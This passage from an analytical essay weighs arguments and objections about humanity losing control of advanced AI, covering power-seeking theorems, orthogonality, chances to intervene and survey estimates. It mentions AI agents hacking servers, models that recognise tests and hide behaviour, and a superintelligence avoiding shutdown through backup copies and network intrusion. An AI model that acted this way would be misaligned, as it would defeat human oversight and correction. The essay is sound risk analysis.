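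But power and intelligence aren't independent, because some ways of gaining access, such as finding flaws in software or persuading people, take intellectual skill. OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers. That access was still far from power over society, and it is hard to say how much further better hacking skills would have taken them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to discover power-seeking early. If a robot sent to get paperclips as quickly as possible drove through red lights or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. This is probably right about systems that misbehave openly, but it is less reassuring about systems that behave differently during tests. Carlsmith describes simulated organisms that a researcher tested one at a time, deleting any that reproduced too quickly. The organisms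 had almost no intelligence, but through selection alone they evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing until it was over. Bengio and colleagues report that leading AI models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, which may be true, but engineers would have to solve it before early tests could reveal power-seeking in the way they expect.

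### Doubts about runaway growth and the theorems on power

Some versions of the argument assume that AI will soon improve itself so fast that people have no time to respond. The philosopher David Thorstad criticises this idea in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas become harder to find. For example, keeping up the regular doubling in the density of computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also argues that research can go only as fast as its slowest necessary step, and that hardware has physical limits.

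The disagreement is about how the size of each improvement compares with the one before. Suppose the first round of self-improvement raises a system's score by 50 points. If each later round adds half as much as the previous one, the total gain never reaches 100 points. If each round adds 10% more than the previous one, the total has no limit. Thorstad's evidence suggests that returns shrink when research effort stays the same. But AI systems can add to that effort, and companies can run far more copies of a model than there are trained researchers. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads suggest that AI is already adding to the effort, though they don't show whether returns are growing or shrinking.

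If Thorstad is right, his argument rules out the most sudden route to loss of control but leaves the others open. Carlsmith puts less weight than some earlier writers on self-improvement and very rapid progress, and premise 5 could come true if systems improve slowly but people eventually cannot correct them.

Thorstad's *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, also from 2024, questions attempts to prove that AI systems would seek power. A simple example illustrates the basic idea of these theorems. Suppose an agent can turn left, which leads to one outcome, or right, which leaves three others open. If its goal is chosen at random, so that each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it has a three in four chance of turning right. If turning left means being shut down, most such agents will avoid shutdown.

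The theorems are weak evidence about real systems because they assume that the agent's goal is random. Developers have a lot of influence over which goals a system might have, as Bengio's 2024 report also points out. In the example, they might train the agent to turn left whenever someone asks. Turning right is also far from taking over the world, since an agent can keep its options open without taking anything away from other people. Carlsmith's informal argument is less vulnerable to these objections because it starts from a capable planner that already has a problematic objective. But it therefore relies on the separate claim that developers will fail to prevent such objectives.

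### Two senses of "intelligence"

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), argue that the standard case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise is that AI may become so intelligent that people lose control of it. This seems to require general intelligence, the full range of what people can do, including asking whether a goal is worth having. The second premise, the "orthogonality thesis", is that a system can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. This seems to require only instrumental intelligence, skill at achieving whatever goal one has. If the sense changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

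In a well-known thought experiment, an AI turns the world into paperclips. If it can think about its goals as well as people can, it might see that making endless paperclips is pointless. Otherwise, it lacks an ability that people have, and perhaps it couldn't outwit them in general. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who has a similar intuition and doesn't believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values.

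This objection has two problems. First, a system that can question a goal may still keep it. Plenty of thoughtful people have done terrible things for causes they had considered carefully. Second, instrumental intelligence may be enough to cause a loss of control. A system can break into a bank or copy itself to another computer without questioning its goals. Carlsmith's version largely avoids the ambiguity because it refers to particular abilities, such as planning and persuasion, rather than to intelligence as a whole. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly. Their criticism is strongest against arguments that move straight from "superintelligent" to "unstoppable".

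### Chances to intervene

Another common objection, which Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct from popular writing, is that people would have many opportunities to stop a dangerous system. They would have to build it, give up control over the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker advises simply not building a "Doomsday Computer". Others add that an AI that depends on people for electricity and chips would have good reason to keep them alive.

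If people had an 80% chance of stopping the system at each of these five points, and the chances were independent, the system would get past all five about once in 3,000 times. The assumption of independence is questionable, because if competition leads people to build the system, it may also lead them to automate its supply of chips and connect it to weapons.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later opportunities would help much once a superintelligence existed. It could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks, and keep backup copies in many places. Power grids and banking might also come to depend on it so heavily that switching it off would be a disaster. Much of this follows from the definition of superintelligence, and a system only somewhat better than people might fail at several of these steps. Gruetzemacher's hardware locks are also meant to work however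 intelligent the system is.

They consider the decision whether to build a superintelligence more promising but see two obstacles. Developers may not recognise a dangerous system in time, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and people don't fully understand how models work. Companies would also have to cooperate. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development, but no leading laboratory joined it. The record looks less bleak after the pauses of 2026, though these were partial and came after accidents.

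Swoboda and colleagues also examine the objection that AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as haste, bias and poor foresight, so it would be enough to work on those failings, which is worth doing anyway. But if every technological disaster counts as a human failing, the claim is true by definition and is no help in deciding what to fix. People may also be unable to overcome their limits sufficiently. The evidence on vigilance and deskilling gives this second reply some support, though it also suggests that rest and practice can help.

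### What people would lose

Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another. A person's goals form a hierarchy, in which lower-level goals serve higher ones. Suppose a town's engineers no longer understand the software that runs its water supply. They have lost control of how the pumps run. But if the water stays clean, and the town can test it and bring in tankers when something goes wrong, people still control whether they have safe water, which is what they care about. A loss of control at the lower level becomes serious when it causes a loss at the higher level, as it could if the town had sold its tankers.

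A definition of control that covers everything from pumps to civilisation leaves open how bad a loss would be. The philosopher Adam Bales, as Chin and colleagues summarise him, describes three forms that disempowerment could take:

- In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people.
- In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want.
- In disenfranchisement, they play the main part in determining humanity's future.

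One of these forms can occur without the other. People whose food supply fails because AI systems have bought the farmland are incapacitated, even if no system gives them orders. If AI systems make every large decision while people live in comfort, those people are disenfranchised but perhaps not incapacitated, and some of them might not mind.

Not everyone agrees that losing control is bad. According to Chin and colleagues, Sven Nyholm points out that controlling yourself is usually good, whereas controlling others can be a form of slavery. If some AI systems came to matter morally, complete control over them might be wrong. Vacek replied that limited but considerable control would still be desirable. Carlsmith also allows for Nyholm's doubt. He assumes only that people should avoid having disempowerment imposed on them by systems they have lost control over, not that they should always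 keep power.

This doubt weakens the argument less than it seems to, at least if control means reliably achieving one's goals. Parents can control their own lives without controlling their adult children, and people might likewise live alongside AI systems they don't command. But they would then have to rely on the systems' goodwill or on rules that the systems obey, and failed oversight would make it hard to know whether the systems were well-meaning or obeyed the rules.

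Chin and colleagues also mention the view that people never had control and so can't lose it. This is partly true, because nobody has ever directed the world economy or planned the course of technology. But people can have some control without having full control. A voter has very little influence over a country, but would still lose that influence if elections stopped. The view is more useful as a warning against comparing a future with AI to an imagined past in which people controlled everything.

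People disagree about whether losing control of an AI would be harmful in itself. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* records both positions. According to one, losing control is itself a psychological harm. The more common position is that it is a hazardous state, which may or may not lead to harm. For example, a car whose driver has fallen asleep on a straight, empty road is in a hazardous state, even though nobody has been hurt yet.

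### How far experts disagree

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A separate group estimated the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. The second outcome is one form of the first and can't be more likely, so these answers are probably better evidence of widespread concern than of the actual probability.

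Swoboda and colleagues point out that Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun, both leading researchers, disagree so widely that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. According to Bengio's 2024 report, this is hard to settle because there is no agreed method for estimating how likely a loss of control is. Experts broadly agreed at the time that existing systems were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of it. In February 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, Bengio and colleagues still saw no immediate risk.

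Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to three questions, which match their three conditions: what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and how people will deploy them. Of the critics discussed so far, LeCun, Landgrebe and Smith mainly dispute premise 2. Narayanan, Kapoor and Timothy Lee dispute premise 3, and Thorstad doubts premise 5. Davidson largely accepts premise 4 but not the conclusion.

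People who agree about the structure of the argument can still reach quite different probabilities for its conclusion. In 2021, Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for six steps, from whether people can build such systems by 2070 to whether losing power to them would be a catastrophe, and got about 5%. In May 2022 he raised this to more than 10%. If each of six steps has a 60% chance, given the ones before it, the overall probability is about 5%. At 70% each, it is about 12%, and at 90% it is about 53%. Someone who finds every step fairly plausible may therefore still think the conclusion unlikely, and modestly raising the probability of each step can more than double the result.
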